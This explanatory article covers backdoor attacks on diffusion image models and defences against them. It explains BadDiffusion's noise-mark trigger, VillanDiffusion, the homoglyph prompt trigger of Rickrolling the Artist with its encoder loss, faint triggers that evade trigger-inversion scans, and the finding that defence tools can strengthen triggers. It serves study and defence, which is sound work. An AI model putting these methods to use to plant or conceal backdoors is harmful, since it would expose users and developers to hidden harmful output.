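# Backdoors, Defences and Safety Fine-Tuning: Preventing Harmful Image Generation in Diffusion Models

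## How image models work, what a backdoor is, and where safeguards act

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, released openly in 2022, is the best-known example. A user types a description, called a prompt, and the model generates a matching image. Because anyone can download the model file, thousands of people have adapted it and built products on it. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in such a file, so that a secret signal, called the trigger, makes the model produce an image the attacker chose.

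Research on backdoors in image models dates from about 2022. Over the same period, researchers have also worked on safety fine-tuning, which means further training or editing of a finished model so that it stops producing sexual, violent or hateful images. Both backdoors and safety fine-tuning change the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so one person's change may survive or undo another's.

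### From noise to picture

Training starts from ordinary images, each of them a grid of numbers. Over a series of steps, the training procedure shrinks those numbers slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, that is, random values drawn from a bell curve. Nobody has to carry out the steps one by one, because a formula gives the noisy picture at any step *t* directly:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

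Here $x_0$ is the original image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 on a schedule the developer fixes in advance. When $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.25, the image has half its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.87. By the last step, almost nothing of the image remains.

The denoising network receives the noisy picture and the step number and has to predict the noise. Training adjusts its weights, written $\theta$, to make this quantity (the loss) as small as possible:

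$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The training loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the predicted noise, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, derive it from a more demanding goal. In theory, each denoising step should match the probability distribution of the slightly cleaner picture. In practice, it is enough to match the means of those distributions, which reduces to predicting the noise.

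The loss contains no term for what a picture shows, so whoever controls the training examples and the "correct" noise controls what the network generates. An attacker can use that control as easily as a developer can.

Generation runs the other way. The program draws a grid of pure noise, the network predicts the noise in it, and the program removes a portion:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

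Here $\beta_t$ sets how much noise step *t* added in training, $\alpha_t$ is $1-\beta_t$, and $\sigma_t z$ is a small amount of fresh noise, which some faster methods leave out. The program repeats the denoising step until a clean picture is left. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt rarely yields the same image twice. The starting noise is therefore an input to the model, just as the prompt is.

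Working on every pixel of a large image is slow, so latent diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion, compress the image first. They run the whole process in this smaller space and then use a decoder to turn the result back into pixels (Gu, 2024, *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*).

### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. The denoising network takes these lists as an extra input, and the loss is otherwise unchanged. The encoder has its own weights, so someone can tamper with it without changing the denoising network.

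Cross-attention connects the two. Inside the denoising network, each region of the half-finished image produces a query, and each token of the prompt supplies a key and a value. The network compares queries with keys, turns the results into proportions, and mixes the values accordingly:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. A region in which a dog is taking shape will draw mostly on the token "dog". Anyone who wants to change what a particular word does to an image, for good or ill, has an obvious place to look in these layers.

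Prompts on their own tend to have a rather weak pull. Classifier-free guidance strengthens it by running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt *c* and once with an empty prompt, and exaggerating the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

When *w* is 1, the prompt has its ordinary effect. Stable Diffusion users commonly set *w* to around 7, which makes the images follow the prompt more closely and vary less. Some safety methods use the same arithmetic with the sign reversed to push images away from a concept.

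Few people train an image model from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune a finished model by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of images, such as one artist's drawings. Training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter takes even less computation. The base weights stay frozen, and training produces only a small correction, which the program adds to them. For a layer whose weights form a table $W$, the adapted layer is $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 16,000. The files are small enough to share easily, and users often load several at once, each of which changes the model with weights that a stranger may have trained.

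### What counts as a harmful image

Researchers in this field mostly use "harmful images" to mean sexual, violent and hateful images and images of self-harm. Many also include pictures of real people in situations they never agreed to. Experiments usually count an image as harmful if a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, labels it that way. This makes counting easy, but whether an image is harmful can depend on who it is for. An anatomy teacher may need a nude figure that a children's service must block.

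The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, but only where the images are realistic and the people identifiable. The ban does not cover cartoons, nudes that show no identifiable person, or medical simulations to which the person depicted has agreed. The law can therefore treat two identical pictures differently depending on whether the person depicted consented, which a classifier cannot determine from the pixels.

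Consent is irrelevant for child sexual abuse material, but jurisdictions still differ in how they treat AI-made images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, sets out some of the differences in *Harm without limits* (2026). In the United Kingdom, AI-made material of this kind is illegal whether or not it looks realistic. American federal prosecutors can use child abuse imagery law when a picture depicts a real child, but depend on obscenity law when it is wholly synthetic. One district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of wholly synthetic images. When a paper reports that a model produced "unsafe" images some percentage of the time, the figure depends on the classifier and list of categories used.

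### The scale of the problem, and the part backdoors play in it

UNICEF (2026) reported in February that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The figure comes from a study with the child-protection network ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL. The most conspicuous episode involved Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which users had undress people in photographs in late 2025 and early 2026. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation of X over the images on 12 January 2026.

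Backdoors had no visible part in this, and the people involved needed no secret trigger. Grok's users typed simple requests, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) attributes the result to guardrails that the company removed or never built. The Internet Watch Foundation, which in 2025 assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, describes offenders who download open models and deliberately customise them. Nudifier sites offer their service openly. The EU's ban on them took effect on 2 December 2026, and *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found most of the biggest sites still accessible that day in at least two member states.

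The absence of known cases is weak evidence that there are none, because a good backdoor goes unnoticed. A user who received one vile picture from an otherwise reliable model would probably assume it was a glitch. Still, researchers planted the backdoors in this literature themselves to study them. The reasons to take the risk seriously are that people often download image models from strangers and that backdoors are easy to plant in experiments.

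### What makes it a backdoor

In a typical attack described by Chou and colleagues, an attacker publishes a model and advertises its quality. A user downloads it, generates some images, computes a standard quality score, and accepts the model if the score is as good as promised. For the attack to work, the model must have what the paper calls high utility, meaning that without the trigger it performs about as well as a clean model. It must also have high specificity, meaning that the trigger makes it produce the target, which is the image or kind of image the attacker chose.

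Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark that brings nine attacks and four defences together for comparison, put the same idea in a compact form. Let $M(y,\epsilon)$ be the image that a clean model makes from prompt *y* and starting noise $\epsilon$, and let $\hat{M}$ be the backdoored model. Then, for ordinary inputs,

$$\hat{M}(y,\epsilon) \approx M(y,\epsilon)$$

while for a prompt or a starting noise that carries the trigger, $\hat{M}$ returns the target. An attacker can pursue both aims in one round of training, by adding a penalty for missing the target to a penalty for drifting from the clean model. The two aims hardly compete. A rare exception costs a network with hundreds of millions of weights very little elsewhere, which is also why ordinary quality tests are so poor at finding it.

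Backdoors were studied earlier in image classifiers, where the worst a trigger can do is produce a wrong label from a fixed list. Image models aren't limited to a fixed list of outputs, so their backdoors can have more varied targets. Lin and colleagues sort these targets into a fixed picture, a patch stamped on the generated picture, an added object, a replaced object and a changed style. The fixed picture is the crudest and easiest to recognise because it has nothing to do with the prompt, whereas replacing an object can leave the rest of the scene as the user described it.

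A backdoor requires somebody to have changed the model beforehand. An untampered model can also produce harmful images, either because a user asks for them directly or because a prompt is worded so that the filter misses something the model can draw. In principle, a backdoor can be distinguished from these cases by giving the same prompt and starting noise to a clean copy of the model. If the clean copy draws the same harmful image, a backdoor is not the cause. In practice, the person who downloaded the model seldom has a clean copy to compare.

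### Who gets hurt, and how

In many backdoor attacks, nobody gives a harmful instruction, so only some backdoors fit Gu's category of harmful instructions, which also includes filter-evading prompts.

A company might make illustrated bedtime stories with a model it downloaded. A parent types an innocent prompt that contains the trigger, and the model produces a hateful picture that neither the parent nor the company wanted. This kind of harm first affects whoever receives the image. The attacker may want to spread propaganda or discredit the company, and needs the trigger to appear in other people's prompts, either because they would type it anyway or because the attacker can slip it in.

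In another scenario, a developer removes a model's ability to draw nudity and releases it as safe, but someone who handled the model earlier has planted a trigger that restores the ability. The person who uses the trigger knows what it does and wants the image. The harm falls on the people depicted and on the developer, who called the model safe in good faith. To succeed, the backdoor must survive the removal and pass the developer's safety tests as well as the ordinary quality tests.

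Secret access of this sort perhaps adds little danger when people run models at home. The Internet Watch Foundation calls open-source systems the tool of choice for offenders, who don't need secret access while these systems can produce such images without it. It matters more when the model runs on a company's servers, beyond the user's control, or when a decision to release the model depends on a test showing that the content has been removed.

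The distinction also affects how to read an experiment. An attack that makes a model show one fixed hateful picture can seriously harm the story company, but it is almost useless to a person who wants unlimited access to forbidden content. A trigger made of a long, random string of characters suits that person, who only has to remember it, but is little threat to the company because no parent will type it by accident.

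### Where safeguards act

Developers can intervene in the training data, the weights, the generation process, and the prompts and images that go in and out. The European Union lists data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filtering among the ways to comply with its ban. The list is open-ended, but it does not include checking a model for hidden rules.

Cleaning the training data means removing unsafe pictures before training begins. In principle it is the most thorough approach, but it takes the most computation to redo, because correcting a mistake means training the model again. A model trained on cleaned data can still produce unsafe images by combining concepts it learned from separate, harmless pictures. Cleaning also offers no protection against a backdoor added later, in a fine-tuned copy or an adapter.

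Some safeguards change the model's weights after training. These include safety fine-tuning methods such as concept erasure, which aims to remove one named concept, such as nudity, and leave the rest of the model intact. The change is saved in the weights, so it still applies when someone downloads the model and runs it at home. A backdoor is also saved in the weights and is copied with them. Experiments are needed to show whether a safety change removes a backdoor, misses it or is itself undone by the next round of fine-tuning.

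Safeguards in the generation process steer each denoising step without changing the model's weights, for instance by using guidance in reverse to push the image away from an unsafe concept. They are easy to add or adjust, but anyone who controls the program that runs the model can remove them just as easily.

Safety filters are separate programs that block a prompt before generation or an image after it. A prompt filter checks for unsafe requests, so it can miss a backdoor triggered by a harmless word or by a mark in the starting noise, which it never checks. An image filter is more likely to stop a backdoor because it examines the image itself, whatever caused it, but it will still miss a target image that it does not classify as harmful. Like steering, filters protect only where the operator keeps them running. The EU regulation takes this into account, so the corrective measures expected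 of a provider who controls a system through a website differ from those expected of one who has released a model openly.

### How researchers measure success

The attack success rate is the share of images generated with the trigger in which a classifier finds the target. If a tester generates 1,000 images with the trigger and the classifier finds the target in 950, the rate is 95%. The rate's accuracy depends on the classifier's. Lin and colleagues use two different judges, an image classifier and the general-purpose model GPT-4o. The rate covers only triggered images and doesn't measure how often the target appears without the trigger, how likely a real user is to activate the trigger, or how harmful the resulting image is. When the target is a fixed image, researchers can instead measure the average squared difference between the output's pixels and the target's, which doesn't require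 a classifier.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how far a set of generated images differs statistically from a set of reference images. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every image into a list of features, and the score compares the averages $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$ (how the features vary together) of the reference set *r* and the generated set *g*:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

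A lower FID is better. Tr stands for the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The trusting user in Chou and colleagues' scenario computes FID before accepting the model, but it offers that user almost no protection. It describes a whole set of images, and a set made without the trigger contains no sign of the backdoor. Even if the trigger turned up by chance in 10 images out of 10,000, those ten would carry a thousandth of the weight in the average. A model can therefore have a low FID and still occasionally produce something appalling. FID also changes with the choice of reference images and the number of images generated, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

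The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions. It turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, often multiplied by 100. Researchers use a high score between a clean prompt and its image as a sign that the model still follows ordinary prompts, and a high score between a triggered image and a description of the attacker's target as a sign that the attack worked. The score doesn't measure safety, since a gory picture that fits a gory prompt scores well. CLIP also often fails to capture who is doing what to whom, so a picture can score highly because it contains all the right objects, yet show a scene quite different from the one the user described.

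## BadDiffusion: a mark in the starting noise that calls up a chosen image

BadDiffusion, which Chou and colleagues released in 2022 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, was the first backdoor to work through the diffusion process itself. Its trigger is a mark, such as a small grey square, added to the starting noise, which makes the model generate one fixed target picture. BadDiffusion doesn't involve prompts, unlike Rickrolling the Artist, an attack from the same period that changed only the text encoder and put the trigger in the prompt.

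### What the user checks and what the attacker controls

The trusting user judges a downloaded checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained model) by its FID on ordinary noise. Normal use doesn't involve adding a pattern to the starting noise, so the user has no reason to try it. The attacker also generates images from marked noise, measures how far their pixels are from the target's, and releases the model only if the difference is small.

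The attacker controls all of training, including the loss. Poisoning someone else's training set with bad pictures isn't enough to plant this backdoor, because the attacker must also change how the training procedure adds noise and which answer it counts as correct. The plausible attacker is therefore someone who publishes models. Chou and colleagues cite Waifu Diffusion, a version of Stable Diffusion that a third party fine-tuned and released, as an example of how readily people use such models. Even if the original model is clean, anyone can fine-tune a backdoor into a copy and upload it.

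### Two routes from noise to image

In ordinary training, the noisy version of an image at step *t* is centred on $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0$, a fainter and fainter copy of the original that ends at zero. For the poisoned share of the examples, BadDiffusion uses a different centre:

$$\text{mean of } x'_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;y + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\right) r$$

Here $y$ is the target and $r$ is a clean training image with the mark stamped on it. The amount of noise around the centre is the same as before. As $t$ grows, the target fades out and the marked image fades in.

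For example, a pixel inside the mark might have a value of 1.0 in the target and −0.2 in the marked image, on the usual scale from −1 to 1. When $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ is 0.5, the mean is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4. The table shows how this pixel changes through the process and compares it with a pixel of value 1.0 in an ordinary training image.

| $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ | Poisoned example | Ordinary example |
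|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

At the noisy end the two pixels differ by 0.2, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so it is almost impossible to tell from a single pixel which kind of example it came from. But the grey square in the main experiments measured 14 by 14 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 588 numbers. If all of them shift by −0.2, their average also shifts by −0.2, but the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only about 0.04. A network can therefore tell the cases apart easily, even though a person looking at the static might see nothing.

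The network therefore learns to treat marked and unmarked noise differently. Given unmarked noise, it removes noise until an ordinary picture appears. For marked noise, the attacker's loss trains it to predict the true noise plus a share of the marked image, so each step removes a little of the mark along with the noise, and the target emerges. On the usual noise schedule, that share is about half at the noisy end and shrinks as the picture clears. The attacker doesn't need to change the program that runs the model, because the starting noise alone determines whether the network produces an ordinary picture or the target.

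### How well it worked

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned two models that Google had published. One generates pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. The other was trained on CelebA-HQ and generates faces at 256 by 256 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the team tried two marks, a grey box and a stop sign, with five targets each. For every model, they generated 10,000 images from marked noise to compare with the target, and another 10,000 from clean noise to compute FID.

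These results are for the grey box and a picture of a hat. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Poison rate | FID without the mark | Squared pixel error with the mark | SSIM with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (published model) | 14.83 | 0.241 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 8.53 | 0.158 | 0.31 |
| 10% | 8.81 | 0.007 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 8.89 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
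| 50% | 10.25 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 19.09 | 0.00001 | 1.00 |

The paper concludes that a 5% poison rate is enough in most CIFAR-10 settings. That conclusion is generous, because the average SSIM at 5% was between 0.27 and 0.65 across all ten combinations of mark and target, and a 10% rate was needed for every combination to pass 0.9. These averages could reflect a mixture of perfect copies and complete misses, so a backdoor trained at 5% may still produce the target often enough for some attackers. A later test of VillanDiffusion, the same team's successor to BadDiffusion, gives an idea of how often. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026), a study of a newer attack, found that VillanDiffusion produced the target in 38% of triggered CIFAR-10 images at a 5% poison rate and in 96% at 10%.

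On CelebA-HQ, the mark was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a picture of a cat. A poison rate of 20% was enough, giving a pixel error of 0.003, compared with 0.385 for the clean model. With the grey box as the mark and the hat as the target, the same face model still had an error of 0.066 at 20%, and the attack needed 30% to reduce it to 0.001. The poison rate a backdoor needs therefore depends on the mark and target.

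FID, for which lower is better, improved in many of these tests, from 14.83 to under 9 on CIFAR-10 and from 8.43 to 7.43 on the faces. A user who compares quality scores would therefore prefer the backdoored file. The most likely cause is that the backdoored models had extra training on the same pictures and the published model did not. Chou and colleagues also tested a clean model with the same extra training, but they give its FID as 28.59 and describe that as better than 14.83. Either the number or the description must be wrong, so the comparison can't show whether the extra training caused the improvement.

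### What a cat can stand in for

The cat was a deliberate substitute for an inappropriate image. It is a good substitute in one respect, because the loss doesn't depend on what a picture shows, so a network that can store a cat can presumably store a violent photograph too. The model that produced the cat was trained on faces, which shows that the target doesn't have to resemble the images the model was built to generate.

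The experiment doesn't show that such a picture would get past a safety filter. An image filter wouldn't normally block a cat, but it might well block the photograph. A fixed target is also easy to block once anyone has seen it, because the model produces nearly the same picture every time. The backdoor doesn't give a model any general ability to make harmful images either, since it returns only one picture, which the attacker must already have.

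The attacker also needs a way to put the mark into the starting noise. Image programs usually generate this noise themselves, and a user can at most choose the seed, the number from which the program generates it. Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that noise triggers have little practical value because the attacker can't reach the noise on the victim's machine. This objection is strong in the earlier example of the story company, where a parent types a prompt and never touches the noise.

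The backdoor also works in image editing, where the user supplies a picture. Chou and colleagues damaged images with blur, lines and missing boxes, then had a backdoored model repair them. The model repaired the unmarked images but replaced the marked ones with the attacker's chosen image. Anyone who can get a marked picture into such an editor can therefore trigger the backdoor, even if the person who uploads the picture doesn't know about the mark.

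### Faster samplers and VillanDiffusion

BadDiffusion was designed for the original way of generating images, which takes about a thousand small steps. Most people use faster samplers, which are rules for getting from noise to picture in perhaps 20 or 50 larger steps, and this gave them some accidental protection. In one test with the stop sign as the mark, switching to a fast sampler called DDIM nearly disabled the backdoor. The average pixel error, measured against the target image, rose from 0.009 with the original method to 0.128 with DDIM, close to the 0.148 of a clean model without the backdoor.

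The same three researchers removed this limit in 2023 with VillanDiffusion, so the choice of sampler was no longer a defence. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (Truong and Le, 2025) describes VillanDiffusion as a general form of the earlier attack, able to work out the altered noise process for a whole family of samplers and model types, including latent diffusion models and models that take a prompt. Some models are still harder to attack. In Truong and Le's 2026 tests on score-based models, an older relative of the kind described here, VillanDiffusion failed completely until half the training examples were poisoned.

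### Clipping and pruning

Chou and colleagues found their best countermeasure by accident. At each step, the program can use the network's prediction to estimate the finished picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Real pixels lie between −1 and 1, so the program can clip the estimate before it takes the next step, replacing any value outside that range with the nearest permitted one. With the grey box, the hat and a 20% poison rate, clipping cut the similarity between triggered images and the target from 1.00 to 0.28, while FID went from 8.89 to 8.90.

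The paper hypothesises that clipping weakens the trigger and pushes generation back onto the clean route. The arithmetic is consistent with this. At the start of generation $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ is about 0.006, and dividing by it magnifies any part of the mark that the prediction has left in. For the pixel in the table above, a network that predicted exactly what the attack trains it to predict would lead to an estimate of about −14.5, when the true target value is 1.0. Clipping changes that estimate to −1. The backdoor depends on the program carrying these out-of-range values from step to step, much more than ordinary generation does.

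Chou and colleagues expected clipping to fail as a defence against stronger attacks or an attacker who knows about it. Clipping hinders one way of encoding the mark but leaves the backdoor in the weights. It also has no direct equivalent in latent diffusion models, whose compressed images have no fixed range of values.

The researchers also tried adversarial neuron pruning, a method borrowed from image classifiers. A backdoored classifier tends to default to the attacker's label when its weights are disturbed in the right way, and they hoped a disturbed diffusion model would likewise reveal its target picture. Sometimes it partly did. But doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, made the error grow instead of shrink. In another run, the recovered picture improved for three rounds and then turned black. The researchers could pick out the best round because they knew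 the target, but a defender wouldn't know it and so couldn't tell when to stop.

### Trigger inversion

A defender who has the model file but doesn't know the trigger can try to reconstruct it. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), whose team included all three BadDiffusion authors, was the first paper to do this for diffusion models. Its method, also called Elijah, starts from the fact that a backdoored network has to remove the mark as well as the noise, so its predictions on marked noise must be shifted in the direction of the mark.

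The search begins with a random pattern $\tau$. The program draws a batch of pure noise, adds $\tau$ to each grid and runs the network once, at the noisiest step. It then averages the predictions. The noise itself averages out to roughly zero, so what remains is the network's response to the pattern. The program adjusts $\tau$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\left\lVert\; \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\,\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\,\big] - \lambda\tau \;\right\rVert$$

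The search looks for a pattern that makes the network output a scaled-down copy of that pattern. An and colleagues set the scale $\lambda$ to 0.5 because that value gave the best detection on a sample of models. The value suits BadDiffusion for a better reason, since the attack trains the network to return about half the mark at this step. A blank pattern also satisfies the equation, so a low score alone doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, and the defender has to test any pattern the search finds.

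Elijah tests a model by adding the recovered pattern to 16 fresh grids of noise and generating a picture from each. A backdoored model should produce the target repeatedly, while a clean model should produce 16 different pictures, probably poor ones because it wasn't trained on such noise. Elijah measures how grainy the pictures are and the average distance between pairs, which is small when they are alike. The defender can set a cut-off using clean models alone, or train a small classifier on clean models and models backdoored by a different attack.

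Finally, the program repairs the model. It keeps a frozen copy and trains the original so that its response to marked noise matches the frozen copy's response to unmarked noise. It also holds the response to unmarked noise steady and continues ordinary training on clean pictures. When An and colleagues left out the ordinary training, twenty updates were enough to disable the attacker's mark, but a new search then found a different pattern that still produced the target. Fine-tuning on clean pictures without the other two parts left the attack success rate close to 100%. The clean pictures can come from the backdoored model itself, which generates normal images when the mark is absent.

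The team tested 151 clean models and 296 backdoored with BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion or TrojDiff, a 2023 attack from another group that blends the mark with the noise differently. The trained classifier was right 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. Repair cut the attack success rate by 99% on average and raised FID by 3%. The recovered pattern usually looked different from the attacker's, but this did no harm because several patterns can trigger the same backdoor.

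A defender with only clean models for comparison has to accept some false alarms, and the team allowed 5%. If one downloaded model in a thousand has a backdoor, a scan of a thousand models would flag about 50 clean ones along with the backdoored one. That error rate may be acceptable for a company checking a single model before building a product on it, but a site that hosts many thousands of models would need a way to sort through the alarms.

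### Better searches

Elijah runs the network once, at a single step, so it needs little computation but has little information to work with. In *TERD* (2024), Mo and colleagues first estimate the trigger from random noise, then refine the estimate by running several steps of generation. They judge the recovered pattern directly, by measuring how far noise that contains it departs from ordinary noise. The same measure can be used to screen noise before it enters a model. They report that TERD correctly identified every backdoored and clean model they tested.

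*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption about how the network responds and searches for any pattern that makes the finished pictures resemble one another. Clean models also have such patterns, which arise naturally in training. These usually produce static or a black rectangle, whereas an attacker normally wants a recognisable picture. Diff-Cleanse therefore penalises patterns whose pictures contain almost no detail or as much as random noise does. It flags a model when the recovered pattern makes a large enough share of the pictures nearly identical.

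To repair the model, Jiang and colleagues find the channels (groups of weights that work as a unit) that respond to the recovered pattern, delete them, and retrain briefly. Removing 1% to 2% of the channels was typically enough. When they deleted single weights instead, the backdoor tended to come back during retraining. In tests on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, their method achieved nearly 100% detection and reduced the backdoors' effect to almost nothing.

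The third line of improvement began with *PureDiffusion* (2024), which criticised Elijah for relying on a single step and for not justifying its scale of 0.5. Truong and Le extended the method in 2025. They calculate how much of the mark a backdoored network should remove at each of many steps, and look for a pattern that fits all of them. They also require that two runs from different noise drift in the same direction, as would happen if both were heading for the same target. The extra evidence helps when the mark is complicated or the poison rate is low, cases in which they found that Elijah and TERD often failed. Their own method detected backdoors almost perfectly.

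The 2025 paper also shows that the search can help attackers. It looks for the pattern that brings up the target most reliably, which can be a better trigger than the attacker's original. An attacker can therefore plant a weak backdoor quickly, then use the defender's own tool to find a stronger trigger for it. Truong and Le raised the success rate of existing attacks to nearly 100% this way, with up to 20 times less training.

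### Triggers that inversion misses

All these searches assume that the trigger shifts the starting noise and that the shift leaves a trace strong enough to follow back to the trigger, but some backdoors don't shift the noise. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024), Li, Ma and Cheng attack models that take extra input besides the noise, and point out that Elijah can't be used there because the noise is the same with and without the trigger. Triggers made of words also leave the noise unchanged, so detecting them requires methods that examine how the model processes the prompt.

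When the trigger is in the noise, an attacker can make it fainter. *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) describes a trade-off for TrojDiff, where a weaker trigger is harder to tell from ordinary noise, while a stronger one can leave visible traces in the generated pictures. Faint triggers are a serious problem for inversion. Elijah recovered only a wrong and noisy pattern when tested against a faint trigger that Li and colleagues had optimised. *UIBDiffusion* (2024), another attack with a barely perceptible trigger, evaded both Elijah and TERD.

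An and colleagues tried to evade their own defence, Elijah, in 2023 and failed. They added the repair loss to the attack's loss so that the model would learn the backdoor and hide it at the same time, but the model didn't learn the backdoor. They also tried leaving the first step clean and starting the shift at the next one, but that failed too. This looked like evidence that a backdoor needs the shift that Elijah detects. The later attacks kept a shift but made it too small or too irregular for the search to find, which the 2023 experiments hadn't tried.

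The most recent tests are two studies from June 2026. Aiken and colleagues designed a backdoor that needs no mark in the starting noise. It activates on its own in a fraction of the images of one chosen class, adding a magenta square as a harmless stand-in for a malicious detail. They ran Elijah 15 times on each of three datasets, restricting the search to the part of the image where the square appears. At its standard setting, Elijah recovered a working trigger in 0 of 15 runs on CIFAR-10, 15 of 15 on a set of German road signs and 12 of 15 on a set of Canadian and American ones. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 raised the CIFAR-10 result to 6 of 15.

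Those successes are less useful than they seem. A pattern counted as recovered if it made the square appear more often than ordinary noise did, and ordinary noise already produced the square in 11% to 14% of images of the affected class. The defender also has to search one class at a time, which means inspecting about 110,000 pictures for five attempts at each of the 43 German road signs, with 512 pictures per attempt. For this backdoor it may be simpler to skip inversion and look at ordinary output, since around six of every 50 pictures of the affected class would contain the square, though a subtler detail than a magenta square would be harder to spot.

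Truong and Le, who wrote PureDiffusion, report the clearest result against inversion in a 2026 study. They tested three defences, including their own, on CIFAR-10 models with different backdoors. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each defence detected.

| Attack | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 15% | 86% | 100% |
| UIBDiffusion | 0% | 0% | 0% |
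| TooBad, with no limit on how strong the trigger is | 10% | 77% | 100% |
| TooBad | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row gives reason for caution about the earlier numbers. Elijah detected VillanDiffusion almost perfectly in its own paper but caught only about one model in seven here, where the mark was a stop sign. In the last two rows, PureDiffusion caught every model backdoored with TooBad, the newer attack, when the trigger was allowed to be conspicuous, but none when it had to be faint. TooBad also needs far less poisoned training data than its predecessors, producing the target in 93% of triggered images at a 1% poison rate.

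Passing Elijah, TERD or PureDiffusion is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean, although a recovered trigger that keeps producing the same recognisable picture is still good evidence of a backdoor. The 2026 comparison didn't include Diff-Cleanse, which looks for repetitive pictures instead of a shift in the network's predictions, or clipping, which needs no search. Either might do better against a faint trigger, but Diff-Cleanse still has to find the trigger before it can detect its effect, and Chou and colleagues never expected clipping to stop an attacker who had prepared for it.

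## Rickrolling the Artist: triggers hidden in the prompt

BadDiffusion's trigger sits in the starting noise, which most users never touch. *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022; published at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2023) puts the trigger in the prompt instead, because users type prompts and many copy them from strangers. The title refers to an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In the paper's main example, a user asks for a boat on a lake and gets a picture of Rick Astley because one letter of the prompt comes from another alphabet.

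The attack changes only the text encoder. The denoising network and the image decoder stay exactly as their publisher released them.

### Training an encoder to misread

Most of the experiments use a homoglyph as the trigger, a character that looks like a Latin letter but has a different character code. The prompt looks normal to a reader, but the encoder receives a different token. Emojis, acronyms and whole words also work.

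The attacker starts with two copies of a clean encoder. One copy, the teacher $E$, stays frozen. The other, the student $\tilde{E}$, is the one the attacker changes, and training makes this loss as small as possible:

$$L = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[d(E(w),\,\tilde{E}(w))\big]}_{\text{ordinary prompts}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[d(E(y),\,\tilde{E}(v\oplus t))\big]}_{\text{prompts with the trigger}}$$

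Here $d$ measures the distance between two encodings by the angle between them, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the backdoor term. The first term keeps the student's encoding of an ordinary prompt $w$ close to the teacher's. The second term inserts the trigger $t$ into a prompt $v$ and pulls the student's encoding of the result towards the teacher's encoding of the attacker's target prompt $y$.

This loss uses no images. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder and a collection of English sentences, but does not need access to the victim's image model. The attack therefore takes little compute, and planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor.

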